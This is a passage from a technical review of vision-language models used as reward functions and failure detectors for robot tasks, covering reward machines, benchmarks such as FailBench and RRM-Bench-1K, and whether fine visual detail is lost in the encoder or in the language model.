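But most of the robot errors came from two questions. The model was 99.3% accurate on whether the cube was in the drawer. The handle colour showed whether the drawer and window were unlocked, and the model was 98.3% accurate on this for the drawer and 97.0% for the window. Its accuracy fell to 74.6% on whether the drawer was open and 59.0% on whether the window was fully open. The window was fully open in only 36% of the frames, so always answering "no" would have been right 64% of the time. In the 3D room, which is also rendered, the VLM found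 97% of the pickups, and 99% of its reports were correct.

Difficulty depended more on the question than on the style of the picture. Colours and missing objects were easy to recognise, but how far a panel had slid was hard to judge. The VLM saw only every tenth frame of the robot recordings, and a program filled in the labels for the frames in between, which must have caused some errors. But the program filled in the lock labels the same way, and they were still accurate.

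The prompt also explained the grid's symbols, identifying the orange cell as the agent and describing how the agent looks when it stands on an object. CLIP had no such explanation of MountainCar. The belief that symbolic images are harder therefore fits CLIP-style models, but these results are evidence against it for a recent generative model that is given the symbols' meanings. The grid tasks were abstract because of the order of events, and the reward machine handled that order. A game with unexplained symbols would be a harder test.

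### Rewards written as code

A VLM can also write the checks as a program, which then runs without the VLM. In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 one image of a task's start and one of its end, and asked it to infer the task, list the relevant objects and divide the task into sub-tasks. GPT-4 then wrote code to find each object and check whether each sub-task was complete.

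In a maze with a locked door, for example, the code identified the key as a yellow shape with more than four corners and counted it as collected when it vanished from the image. The code counted the door as open when its outline changed from roughly square to a narrow rectangle. With extra rewards from these checks, an agent learned to solve an 8-by-8 version of the maze, which it could not do with only the reward for the final goal.

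Before training, a program tested the code on two expert recordings and 100 recordings of random behaviour. GPT-4 had to try again unless every sub-task was complete in the expert recordings and rarely complete in the random ones. Most pieces of code needed a few attempts, and the code for recognising an M-shaped block failed 11 times. This test catches checks that are too lenient or too strict, but it can miss a check that tests for the wrong thing if experts also do that thing and random agents seldom do.

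The code relied on colour and shape, so shadows, overlapping objects and objects of similar colour caused errors. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) avoided reading images by having GPT-4o write a reward machine and Python code for the labels that uses the simulator's internal information. Their agent solved three long maze tasks on which every baseline failed, and in a Minecraft-like world it learned to gather wood, stone and iron before mining a diamond. In a separate comparison on 1,000 tasks, graded by another language model, larger open models wrote correct machines and code more often. But a real kitchen has no such internal information to read. Wang and colleagues add that some states, such as the shape of a crumpled cloth, are hard to describe exactly even in a simulator.

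*Subgoals as Compass* uses example images instead of code to define the parts of a goal. It divides an expert's run through a similar maze into 20 ordered stages, with two labelled images for each. It then uses CLIP's features and these examples to assign each stage a probability, and the reward is the average stage number weighted by those probabilities. An agent trained on this reward solved the maze almost every time. A CLIP reward for the final goal failed, and so did a sum of CLIP rewards for written sub-goals, so dividing the goal in words was not enough when CLIP could not distinguish the parts. On the harder task of getting a humanoid to stand up, the method produced no successful policy, partly because irrelevant poses looked too much like the examples.

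### Wrong parts and goals without parts

A reward machine gives a definite score even when its parts are wrong. Suppose the instruction is "Rinse the red cup, then put it on the shelf", and the language model writes the first event as "the cup is under the tap". A robot that holds the cup under a dry tap and then puts it on the shelf gets the full reward without rinsing it, even though every label is correct. A belief over states doesn't help, because it allows for errors in the labels but assumes that the machine is right.

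Even the instruction for the coloured squares can be read in two ways. The machine above ignores red if it comes before blue, but someone else might count that as a failure, which would change a single transition in the machine. Parac and Ardon could count the wrong machines only because they had machines written by experts to compare them with.

The best reply is that a person can read a reward machine before training starts, which is much easier than checking thousands of scores. Creus Castanver and colleagues let a person approve the machine or send back corrections. This works if the person notices missing conditions, which are easier to overlook than wrong ones.

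Some goals don't fit this format. A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can count to three but can't check that two shelves hold equal numbers of cups when there is no limit on the number. Goals that describe a general quality, such as a tidy bedroom, are a more common problem, because a robot can satisfy a short list of parts without achieving the goal. If the parts are "nothing on the floor" and "nothing on the bed", it can push everything into the wardrobe. Making "the room is tidy" a single proposition avoids the list, but the VLM then has to judge the whole goal again, so the reward machine adds nothing. Pairwise comparisons between images could help. For "wash the dishes, then tidy the kitchen", a reward machine could check the order, and the comparisons could be used to judge the tidying.

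## Whether fine detail is lost in seeing or in judging

The four views imply different explanations of why VLMs miss small details. Waiting for larger models makes most sense if present models see poorly, while a better question helps only if the model can already see the detail. Suppose a robot pushes a peg towards a hole, the peg stops two millimetres short, and a VLM calls the attempt a success. The gap could have gone missing at any of four points:

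| Where the detail goes missing | What we should then find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Camera view | People watching the same recording can't tell either | A closer or extra camera, or another kind of sensor |
| Image encoder | People can tell, but the encoder's vectors don't contain the answer | A different encoder, or a larger image of the peg |
| Passage from encoder to language model | The encoder's vectors contain the answer, but the vectors that reach the language model don't | Retraining the connection |
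| Final judgment | Vectors inside the language model contain the answer, but its reply is wrong | A different question, or training the language model |

A small network, often called a projector or connector, turns the encoder's vectors into vectors the language model can process. Researchers test what a set of vectors contains with a probe, a simple procedure for trying to get the answer from the vectors without the rest of the model. The probe might compare two vectors directly or train a small classifier on many of them. Success shows that the information is there, but failure is less conclusive because the vectors may hold the answer in a form too complicated for the probe.

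### Robot attempts from 14 sources

The broadest evidence about robots comes from FailBench, which appeared in September 2026. Navasardyan and colleagues assembled 2,197 recorded attempts, 1,176 of them failures, from 12 real-world and two simulated sources, and kept each source's outcome labels. Three-quarters of the failures occurred naturally, and most of the others were staged or made by altering recordings of successful attempts. A model receives the instruction and the recording, and answers whether the attempt succeeded.

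The 13 detectors were six general-purpose VLMs, two models trained for robot work and five specialised failure detectors. The specialised detectors mostly did worse than the general-purpose models. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest mean balanced accuracy, 0.77, followed by the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 with 0.75. The panel leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so current models could do better than 0.77.

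Scores varied widely between sources, as these five show:

| Balanced accuracy | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 | Mean of 13 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks with staged failures | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Moving items between bins | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Picking, placing and pushing | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Stacking, inserting, clipping and folding | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Assembling and disassembling parts | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

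Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the differences to the evidence each verdict requires. They say detection is nearly perfect when an object's visible movement decides the outcome, but close to guessing when the outcome depends on contact, such as whether the gripper is holding a part. The assembly recordings fit this explanation, since no detector scored above 0.60 on them.

The account is plausible, but Navasardyan and colleagues say it has no statistical support. It comes from reading a small share of the errors by hand, without a fixed protocol, and they did not label the recordings by type of evidence. The sources also differ in other ways. Assembly involves small parts, and a viewer may need to know the task board to tell a finished step from an unfinished one. In the bin recordings, 61 of the 67 failures are attempts that ran out of time, which may be easier to recognise than a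 slipped grasp. With only 124 assembly recordings, a score of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.09. Gemma 4 scored 0.61 in a second run, with settings that made its answers less random.

### What the cameras recorded

Asking people to judge the same recordings would test the camera explanation directly, but FailBench has no human score. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the benchmark and replaced any recording whose label was wrong or ambiguous, which is indirect evidence that a person could usually see what had happened in that quarter.

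It is harder to tell whether errors about contact come from seeing or judging, because a part can look fully inserted from every angle and still be loose. Four of the sources, including the assembly recordings, also contain force measurements or sound, which might reveal such a failure, but the detectors received only images. Some of the assembly errors may therefore be unavoidable for any model that uses only images.

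In other errors, the images clearly contained the evidence. One robot was supposed to put grapes in a box, but its gripper never closed. In one camera view the grapes seemed to be between the jaws, but the other two views showed them still on the table. The VLM received all three views and answered "success". It had failed to compare the views, so adding another camera would hardly have helped.

### A bias towards success

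Gemma 4 writes out its reasoning, so Navasardyan and colleagues could read how it reached some of its wrong answers. It often identified the right thing to check but accepted the attempt anyway. In one case, a robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma 4 considered whether the toy was inside the drawer or just in front of it, then judged the attempt a success without settling the question. Its reasoning on a failed stacking attempt ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another recording, an apple fell before it reached the bowl and was not in any later frame, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl.

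These examples suggest that the model answers "success" unless it detects clear evidence of failure, although its written reasoning is only a rough guide to what produced its answers. Two of the specialised detectors had the opposite bias and answered "failure" to nearly everything.

A bias of this kind can make a model seem to perceive less than it does. Suppose a model internally assigns a probability of success of 0.9 to every success and 0.6 to every failure. If it answers "success" whenever the probability is above 0.5, it accepts everything and has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing. But its AUROC would be a perfect 1, and a threshold of 0.75 would correct every error. FailBench records only yes-or-no answers, so its results can't show how many errors a different threshold would correct.

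Gemma's reasoning was longer on average when its answer was wrong (1,868 characters) than when it was right (1,464). This doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the mistakes, because difficult recordings could lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. But it is evidence against the idea that the model gets hard cases wrong because it reasons too little about them.

### Cropping to the deciding region

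Navasardyan and colleagues also tried to help the detectors by cropping the fixed-camera images. A VLM received the instruction and four frames of the recording, but not the outcome, and drew one rectangle around the region needed to judge the outcome. A program cropped the images to that rectangle, and the detector then judged the attempt with its usual prompt.

With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Accuracy rose by nearly 11 points on one of the simulated sources, where the scene is wide and the important object is small, but fell by four to five points on two of the real-world sources. On assembly, it rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

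Why cropping helps matters more here than how much. It could give the encoder a sharper view of the peg, or it could remove distractions. Navasardyan and colleagues compared three treatments of the same rectangles, with Gemma 4 as the detector:

| Image given to the detector | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full frame | 0.768 |
| Full frame, blacked out outside the rectangle | 0.784 |
| Crop at its original size | 0.787 |
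| Crop enlarged to the size of the full frame | 0.774 |

Blacking out the surroundings worked almost as well as cropping, even though it leaves the peg the same size. Enlarging the crop spreads the peg over more of the encoder's input, but it helped least. So most of the gain seems to come from removing distractions. The evidence isn't decisive, because the differences between the treatments are small and enlarging an image can't add detail that the camera missed. The surroundings may also interfere inside the encoder, before the language model receives anything.

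*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on general questions about images. Its method finds the relevant regions from the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the image influences the processing, and masks parts of the image so that those regions stand out. Accuracy improved in four families of open models without any training, so the models had evidently located the evidence but used it too little.

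### Different images with nearly the same vector

Earlier work suggests that the encoder loses fine detail. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong, Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of images that CLIP can barely tell apart. They collected pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. A person then identified how the images differed. In one pair, a dog faces left in one image and right in the other.

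They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs. People answered 95.7% of them correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so guessing would give 25%. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that.

Tong and colleagues sorted the pairs into nine types of difference and asked CLIP-style models to match 15 pairs of each type to their descriptions. Across all the models they tested, greater size and more training data helped with colour and with the state or condition of an object, but not with the other seven types. On state, OpenAI's model with 428 million parameters matched 20% of the pairs, and a model with 5 billion parameters matched 67%. On orientation, both matched 13%. This gives some reason to doubt the hope of Rocamonde and colleagues that larger CLIP models would solve most problems. A bigger encoder of this kind might well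 detect an open drawer but still miss that a cup is lying the wrong way round.

VLMs built on CLIP had trouble with the same types of difference as CLIP itself. Tong and colleagues concluded that the encoder was a bottleneck, and mixed DINOv2's features into the VLM LLaVA. A larger share of DINOv2 features made the model better at visual detail but worse at following instructions. Alternating the vectors from the two encoders, instead of adding them, avoided most of that decline.

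However, nearly identical vectors can still preserve the detail. For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.95 leaves a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32. That is small compared with the distance of 1.41 between unrelated vectors, but a network trained to detect the difference could still do so. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) supports this. LLaVA-1.5 far outscored CLIP on many difficult visual tests, even though it used the same CLIP encoder, which its training had left unchanged. According to *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025), this is because matching an image to a sentence by similarity uses only the simplest structure in the vectors, whereas a language model can extract more complicated patterns.

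The encoder problem is therefore most serious for rewards that use CLIP's similarity directly, because they have no later stage that could recover a faint difference. This problem could explain why Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid never learned to cross its arms.

Detail can also disappear just before encoding, when a program shrinks the image to fit. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) includes HR-Bench, a benchmark made for details that are often lost this way. If a frame 3,840 pixels wide is shrunk to 336, the input width of one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, a 20-pixel gap becomes less than two pixels wide. Cropping the frame before shrinking it would preserve the gap.

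### Information that the language model doesn't use

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to a stage after the vision encoder. They gave open VLMs tasks such as judging depth or finding the same point on an object in two images. The models did far worse than a direct readout of their own encoders, and often hardly better than guessing.

Fu and colleagues probed the visual vectors at every layer of the model. The probes were about as accurate as they were on the encoder alone, so the detail survived the passage into the language model and through its layers. They also trained up to ten extra vectors placed before the question, which amounts to searching for a better prompt, but accuracy improved only a little. When they retrained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, retraining the language model helped most.

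Their result seems to conflict with *Response Wide Shut* (2024), which traced poor recognition of fine-grained categories largely to the projection and its alignment with the language model. But that explanation covers both what gets through the projection and how the language model interprets it. The tasks also differ, because naming a category requires linking a visual feature to a word, while matching two points doesn't. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) measures the loss in the connector separately, by training a network to reconstruct the encoder's vector for each image patch from the connector's output. The squared distance between the original and reconstructed vectors shows which parts of the image lost the most information. A large error matters for a reward only if the lost feature was relevant to the goal.

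Why would a language model ignore information it has? Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, argue that it relies on names. They asked VLMs to match a marked shape in one image to one of four shapes in another. Some were familiar, such as stars and circles, and others were random squiggles. They compared the answers with a probe that picks the shape whose internal vectors are most similar to those of the marked one. For Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

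| Accuracy | Familiar shapes | Squiggles |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 99.7% | 57.1% |
| Answer after step-by-step reasoning | 99.9% | 37.7% |
| Probe | 100% | 86.1% |

Reasoning made the model much worse on the squiggles. Shahgir and colleagues found that it invented verbal descriptions of them, which then misled it. Unlike the figures on the length of Gemma's reasoning, this comparison used the same images with and without reasoning, so it shows that reasoning in words can make a model perform worse.

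The probe has an advantage because it gets the position of each shape, while the model has to find the labels in the image. Even so, training brought the model's performance much closer to the probe's. Teaching the model made-up names for the squiggles improved its answers, and training it directly on the matching task helped more, apparently because the model learned to compare the shapes without naming them.

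Many details in robot tasks have no short name, such as the exact angle of a gripper or the width of a gap under a peg. If the same mechanism applies to them, asking a VLM to describe the scene first could make its judgments worse, and training on comparisons between images should help. The critic built by Sudhakar and colleagues fits this prediction, since it judges millimetre-scale differences after training on image pairs. RoboReward also supports it, because training made the model more accurate even though Lee and colleagues left its image encoder unchanged. The encoder's vectors must have held information that the original model had not used, though some of the improvement probably came from learning the grading scale.

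### Perception tests in 2026

Most of the models in these studies are small and open, so the leading commercial models may not share their weaknesses. Tests from 2026 show that the leading models still miss things people see easily, but that some of the gaps are closing quickly.

*BabyVision* (January 2026) presented 388 questions that depend as little as possible on language, including some about fine differences. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7, compared with 94.1 for adults. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) used tasks that require looking at an image repeatedly, so a single description isn't enough. People solved 96.1% of them, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Much of the gap remained when models could write and run their own image-processing code. Judging a robot can also require repeated looking, as when one camera showed the grapes in the gripper and two others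 showed them on the table.

The newest results, from November, are in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 2,876 questions that three people had all answered correctly. A model gets credit if at least one of three tries is right. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 37.2%. From Sol to Astra, the score on fine-grained discrimination, the most relevant category here, rose from 46.4% to 83.4%. Counting improved less, from 10.7% to 27.5%.

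These percentages don't estimate how often the models err in daily use, because Su and colleagues removed questions that were easy for models. They also don't show how GPT-6 Astra would do on FailBench, since the questions are about still images, not robot recordings. But a rise of 37 points in one category between two models from the same company is a good reason not to treat FailBench's 0.77 as a lasting limit.

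Some of the remaining errors resemble the apple that was never in the bowl. When a comic-book speech bubble contained the misspelled word "cirto", four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, read it in all three tries as "grito" (Spanish for "shout"), a word that the context made likely. Similarly, *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models kept their answers about optical illusions after the images were changed to make those answers wrong. The same method could be used to test reward judgments by comparing two recordings that differ only in the deciding detail and checking whether the model's verdict changes.

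### Which explanation fits which error

Poor judgment is the best explanation when a model raises the right doubt and then ignores it, reports an object that isn't there, or overlooks a view that contradicts its answer. Some simple remedies are to ask the model for positive evidence of success, set the threshold using labelled examples, or hide irrelevant parts of the image. FailBench's results with cropping suggest that such measures bring modest gains.

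When a vision-language model misses small differences in shape or position that have no name, the most likely cause is that the language model fails to use the detail the encoder provides. Rewording the question does little to reduce these errors, and longer reasoning can increase them. Training the model on close comparisons has worked best. Errors in CLIP-style rewards, especially about orientation, are more likely to occur because the encoder doesn't capture the detail, and the remedy is a different encoder or a generative model. There is least evidence that the connection between the encoder and the language model causes the errors.

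The near-chance results on contact-heavy assembly remain unexplained. If people watching the same recordings also failed, the robot would need force sensors or closer cameras, and a better VLM would not help. If people succeeded, probing the encoder could show whether to replace it or train the language model.

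## Whether scores follow the goal or the look of progress

A model can detect every detail of a recording and still give a high score for the wrong reason. As a robot successfully puts a cup on a shelf, its arm moves, time passes and the task gets closer to completion, so a progress score that rises throughout could be tracking any of the three. These diverge only when something goes wrong, such as when the cup falls off the shelf and the robot keeps moving.

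### A perfect result for a clock

Value-order correlation (VOC) uses only successful recordings, so it can't show whether a score tracks the goal or only the look of progress. Liang and colleagues' tests on RRM-Bench-1K included a control whose score was just how much of the recording had elapsed. Its VOC was 1.000, higher than that of any model they tested.

VOC can also penalise accurate scores. Suppose a robot drops the cup, fetches it after it rolls away, and puts it on the shelf. If true progress at five moments is 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0, a judge that reports exactly these values gets a VOC of 0.7, while one that reports only elapsed time gets 1. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares predictions with progress labels that decrease during mistakes, rather than with the order of the frames.

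Progress labels can correlate closely with elapsed time and still show many setbacks. For a robot handling cloth, *UR-VC* (2026) corrects time-based progress labels according to how the cloth looks. The corrected labels correlated with elapsed time at 0.98, but in 13.4% of frames they showed progress falling over a window of about 1.7 seconds. In one recording, a slipping grasp put wrinkles back into the cloth while the time-based label kept rising. The 13.4% is the method's own estimate, not a human count.

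### Labels that withdraw credit

RRM-Bench-1K contains 1,117 videos of five kinds of real robot attempting 52 tasks, with up to three cameras recording each attempt. The robots ran learned policies on RoboChallenge, a platform that tests policies on standard tasks, so their failures occurred naturally.

For each task, Liang and colleagues listed the conditions set by the instruction, such as each object reaching its destination. Annotators then marked when the robot met a condition, tried and failed to meet one, or undid one it had met. A program converts these marks into a score for every moment. The robot loses credit if it undoes a placement that has to last, but it keeps credit for a required action after moving on.

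In one recording, a robot that is supposed to put books back gets a book onto the shelf, then sweeps both off the table at 19.6 seconds. One label falls to 0, while a second, which keeps credit for every completed action, ends at 0.25. The two labels end at different values in more than a third of the attempts.

Ordinary recordings contain few cases in which real progress and the appearance of progress differ, so Liang and colleagues collected such cases in four "contrast suites":

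| Suite | Example | What the judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The robot makes a watering motion, but the plant gets no water | Score it below an attempt that waters the plant |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score it below an attempt that uses the right basket |
| Persistence/Reversal | Three attempts to put a flower in a vase fail before two flowers stay in | Lower the score after each failure and keep credit only for flowers that stay |
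| Visibility | The robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer, but the wrist camera faces the drawer's front | Report that the view is insufficient, or at least greater uncertainty |

Liang and colleagues plotted nine models' scores on each of these examples. After the failed watering, six models kept or raised their scores. After the product went into the wrong basket, only one model's score ended near zero, and Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full progress.

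### Choosing among finished attempts

The full study covers 27 evaluators: seven general-purpose VLMs, 19 specialised reward models, and one model that returns probabilities for fixed answers. The best were good at ranking whole attempts. In the 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt in 85% of tasks, and Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model with 27 billion parameters, did so in 75%. TOPReward did so in 38%, below the 44% expected from a random choice.

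Final scores also helped to select complete attempts. About 47% of all attempts were complete, but among the tenth that each judge scored highest, the share was 100% for Robometer, 93% for RoboReward and 87% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Some specialised models did no better than chance, including VLAC-8B at 40%. The ranking mixes tasks, so a judge could raise its share somewhat just by favouring easy ones.

The failed attempts in the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites are harder to filter out because they look like successes. Liang and colleagues counted how many of these 34 attempts got a final score at least as high as that of the median completed attempt at the same task. Few did with the best judges, whose final scores mostly followed the goal: 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer. The share was 56% for TOPReward and 72% for VLAC-8B.

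### Noticing lost progress

Scores during an attempt were much less reliable. Liang and colleagues tested them with a method adapted from RoboPulse++, a benchmark in *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026). For that benchmark, people labelled whether progress rose or fell in 2,244 intervals of robot recordings. Direction is easier to label than an exact percentage, because two people can agree that a robot is undoing its work without agreeing whether the task was 40% or 50% complete. RRM-Bench-1K applies the test to 17,381 one-second steps in which true progress changes, including 1,702 (9.8%) in which it falls.

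A judge that always answered "rising" would therefore be right 90% of the time, so Liang and colleagues report recall (here, the share of real falls that the judge reports) and precision (the share of reported falls that are real). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high. With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1, for example, F1 is just 0.18.

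| Judge | VOC | Recall of falls | Precision on falls | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | – | 0 |
| RoboReward (4B) | 0.807 | 0.044 | 0.209 | 0.072 |
| TOPReward (8B) | 0.379 | 0.503 | 0.111 | 0.182 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.263 | 0.181 | 0.214 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.472 | 0.172 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pairs | – | 0.355 | 0.326 | 0.340 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequences | 0.898 | 0.244 | 0.736 | 0.366 |

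RoboReward had one of the highest VOCs among the specialised models but the lowest F1 on falls in progress. It gives only five grades, and its output stayed the same on 73% of the steps. Such coarse grading hardly matters for filtering finished attempts, which RoboReward did well. TOPReward found half of the falls, but only because it reported falls so often, including on 44% of the steps where progress was rising. Larger versions of the same model did little better.

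Liang and colleagues asked the general models two kinds of question. For the pair question, they showed two images taken one second apart and asked whether the second was closer to the goal or further from it. For the sequence question, they showed one image per second from the whole recording, asked for a completion percentage for each, and used a program to compare neighbouring percentages. GPT-6.1 Sol found roughly 600 of the 1,702 falls with pairs and about 415 with sequences, but it raised about 1,250 false alarms with pairs and about 150 with sequences. All seven general models found more falls with pairs but also raised more false alarms.

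The two questions differ in more than the amount of context. The pair question doesn't allow "no change" as an answer. In a sequence, the model can give two images the same percentage, which may miss a loss of progress but can't raise a false alarm. The sequence also includes images from later in the recording, which a program watching a live robot would not have, so the sequence question's precision of 0.736 may be too high an estimate for live use.

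The labels may also make some judges look worse than they are. About half of the falls in labeled progress mark the end of a failed attempt, when the labeling program withdraws credit it gave while the robot was trying. A judge that never gave this credit has none to withdraw, but the test still counts a miss. Robometer's scores could also miss a brief fall, because it scored only eight frames per recording and a program filled in the rest. However, the test leaves out seconds in which true progress stays the same, so it doesn't count false alarms at those moments.

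Liang and colleagues also looked at 131 attempts in which progress fell at some point or the task remained unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated more closely with elapsed time than with true progress in most of these attempts. But the median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every evaluator, so any lean towards elapsed time was slight.

### Drops and wrong placements

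On RRM-Bench-1K, VLMs also notice drops more often than wrong placements. The benchmark has 704 falls that follow a dropped object or a failed release, and 54 that follow a placement at the wrong destination. A judge that reports many falls will catch some of each by chance, so Liang and colleagues compared each judge's recall for each cause with how often it reported a fall overall. The general VLMs' recall exceeded that rate by 10 to 36 percentage points for drops, but never by more than 4 points for wrong placements. With sequence questions, they caught 12% to 39% of the drops and at most 6% of the wrong placements.

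When a robot puts a product in the wrong basket, it grasps, carries and releases the product just as it would in a successful attempt. To detect the error, a model must understand which basket the instruction calls for and recognize which one the robot used. The detail that distinguishes the baskets may occupy only a small part of the image.

Specialised models did somewhat better on wrong placements. Robometer and VLAC-2B caught them at a rate 19 percentage points above their overall rate of reporting falls, but no specialised model caught more than half.

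General VLMs take the instruction into account at least partly. In another test, Liang and colleagues scored the same moment of a recording under a narrow instruction that the robot had completed and a full instruction that it hadn't. With sequence questions, the general VLMs gave the narrow instruction the higher score in 68% to 90% of cases. The four Robo-Dopamine models did so in only 29% to 38%.

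*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in Robo-Dopamine with a different test. It kept each successful recording the same but changed the object, action, placement or constraint in the instruction. In more than half of these comparisons, the Robo-Dopamine models' scores rose equally under the right and wrong instructions. GPT-6.1 Sol favoured the right instruction in 87% of cases when the placement had changed, but in only 61% when the object had changed. It favoured the right instruction over all four altered versions for 47% of recordings.

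GPT-6.1 Sol did well when the written placement changed, yet general models' scores hardly changed in response to real wrong placements. One possible explanation is that GPT-6.1 Sol's score didn't rise while the robot was carrying the product to the wrong basket, so there was no increase to reverse on release. This fits its low rate of high final scores for failed attempts. Another possible explanation is that a wrong destination is easier to recognise in the finished scene than at the moment of release. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

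### When the camera misses the outcome

Liang and colleagues also labelled whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task. They compared 347 videos with a reduced view against sufficient views of the same attempts. They scored evaluators by Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls. Always answering "rising" scores 0.474, higher than half of the 18 specialised models they tested with a single camera. With the reduced view, Macro-F1 dropped for 24 of 26 evaluators, including GPT-6.1 Sol with sequence questions, which dropped from 0.559 to 0.491.

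In 22 videos, the camera did not show any of the task. Six of the seven general VLMs still reported progress on 55% to 99% of the steps when given pair questions. Their scores stayed almost constant with sequence questions, which is more sensible but counts as an error in the direction test.

None of the 27 evaluators could report that the view was insufficient, partly because the pair prompt required one of two answers and the sequence prompt required a number for every image. The result therefore shows a gap in how people use these evaluators. GPT-6.1 Sol might still recognise a useless view if the prompt allowed that answer.

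A low score is misleading when the images don't show whether an attempt succeeded. In the drawer example, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the successful attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera. A program that filtered recordings by their wrist-camera scores would discard this success.

Extra camera views can supply evidence missing from a single view. GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 on falls rose from 0.348 to 0.514 when it received three synchronised views with each pair question. For sequence questions, however, asking about each view separately and taking a majority vote worked better than showing all the views together.

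### Mistakes followed by recovery

Two other benchmarks from October 2026 test what happens after a mistake. One of them, RoboValue, has 2,792 test recordings of 15 simulated and 20 real tasks. Its Cycle-VOC test plays a successful recording forwards and then backwards as one continuous video, so scores should rise in the first half and fall in the second. The result is the average of two correlations, one for each half, between the scores and the expected direction. Scores that simply rise with elapsed time get +1 for the first half and −1 for the second, which gives a Cycle-VOC of 0.

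| Judge | VOC | Cycle-VOC |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward (32B) | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| RoboReward (8B) | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Robometer | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 |

If TOPReward's correlation in the forward half was close to its ordinary VOC, its correlation in the backward half must have been about −0.43, which means its score tended to keep rising while the video showed the task being undone.

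Robometer and GPT-6.1 Sol did far better here than their recall of natural falls would suggest. The different measures may explain some of the gap, but the backward half is probably also easier, since it undoes an entire task over many seconds, while a real setback may last only one second. Robometer had also seen rewound videos in training. Cycle-VOC is good at exposing a score that simply rises with time, but a high result doesn't show that a model will detect a brief setback, such as a cup slipping.

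For a more realistic test, operators steered robots through a mistake and then either carried on without correcting it, corrected it, or tried to correct it and failed. Liu and colleagues expect the score to fall at the mistake in every case. It should then not rise if the robot carries on without a correction, should keep rising through a successful correction, and should rise during a failed correction but fall once the failure is visible. GPT-6.1 Sol passed in 23% of cases with uncorrected mistakes, 43% with successful corrections and 32% with failed corrections. A score that moved up or down at random would pass in about 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. The model therefore recognised successful corrections better than chance, but not uncorrected mistakes. The rule for uncorrected mistakes is debatable, though, because the robot may go on to complete other parts of the task that deserve credit.

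Wang and colleagues provide more data on mistakes, but for only two tasks. Their dataset, ReSTEP, has 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. In 263 of them, the robot makes a mistake such as closing its gripper on nothing or dropping an object, and every recording ends in success. The progress label normally rises steadily within each stage of the task. During a mistake it falls in each frame by

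β = min(α, v/L)

where α is the rate at which the label was rising before, v is progress just before the mistake and L is the length of the mistake in frames. If v is 0.4, α is 0.02 and the mistake lasts 10 frames, the label falls to 0.2. It then rises again to reach the planned value at the end of the stage.

The size of the fall thus depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on what the robot lost, so an empty grasp and a dropped bottle can get the same penalty. RRM-Bench-1K's labels follow the goal more closely because they withdraw credit for particular conditions. ReSTEP also contains no failed endings, so it can't test whether a judge rewards them. It is useful for training because it marks real mistakes frame by frame.

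Wang and colleagues trained a progress model, REMORA, on these labels. It keeps a memory of earlier images and predicts a probability for each level of progress. If a scene could belong to an early or a late stage, the prediction may have two peaks, and its median can jump between them from frame to frame. REMORA instead uses the peak closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contained mistakes, this reduced the average error from 0.060 to 0.033. An earlier model, SARM, trained on the same labels, had an error of 0.035 and ordered the moments of each recording slightly better.

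### Which uses current scores can support

Choosing the best of several finished attempts, or filtering a large set of recordings for training, requires only that better attempts get higher final scores. The strongest evaluators can already do both if the camera shows the outcome. Because models differ so much, a new evaluator is still worth testing on some labelled failures of the same task, especially failures that look like successes.

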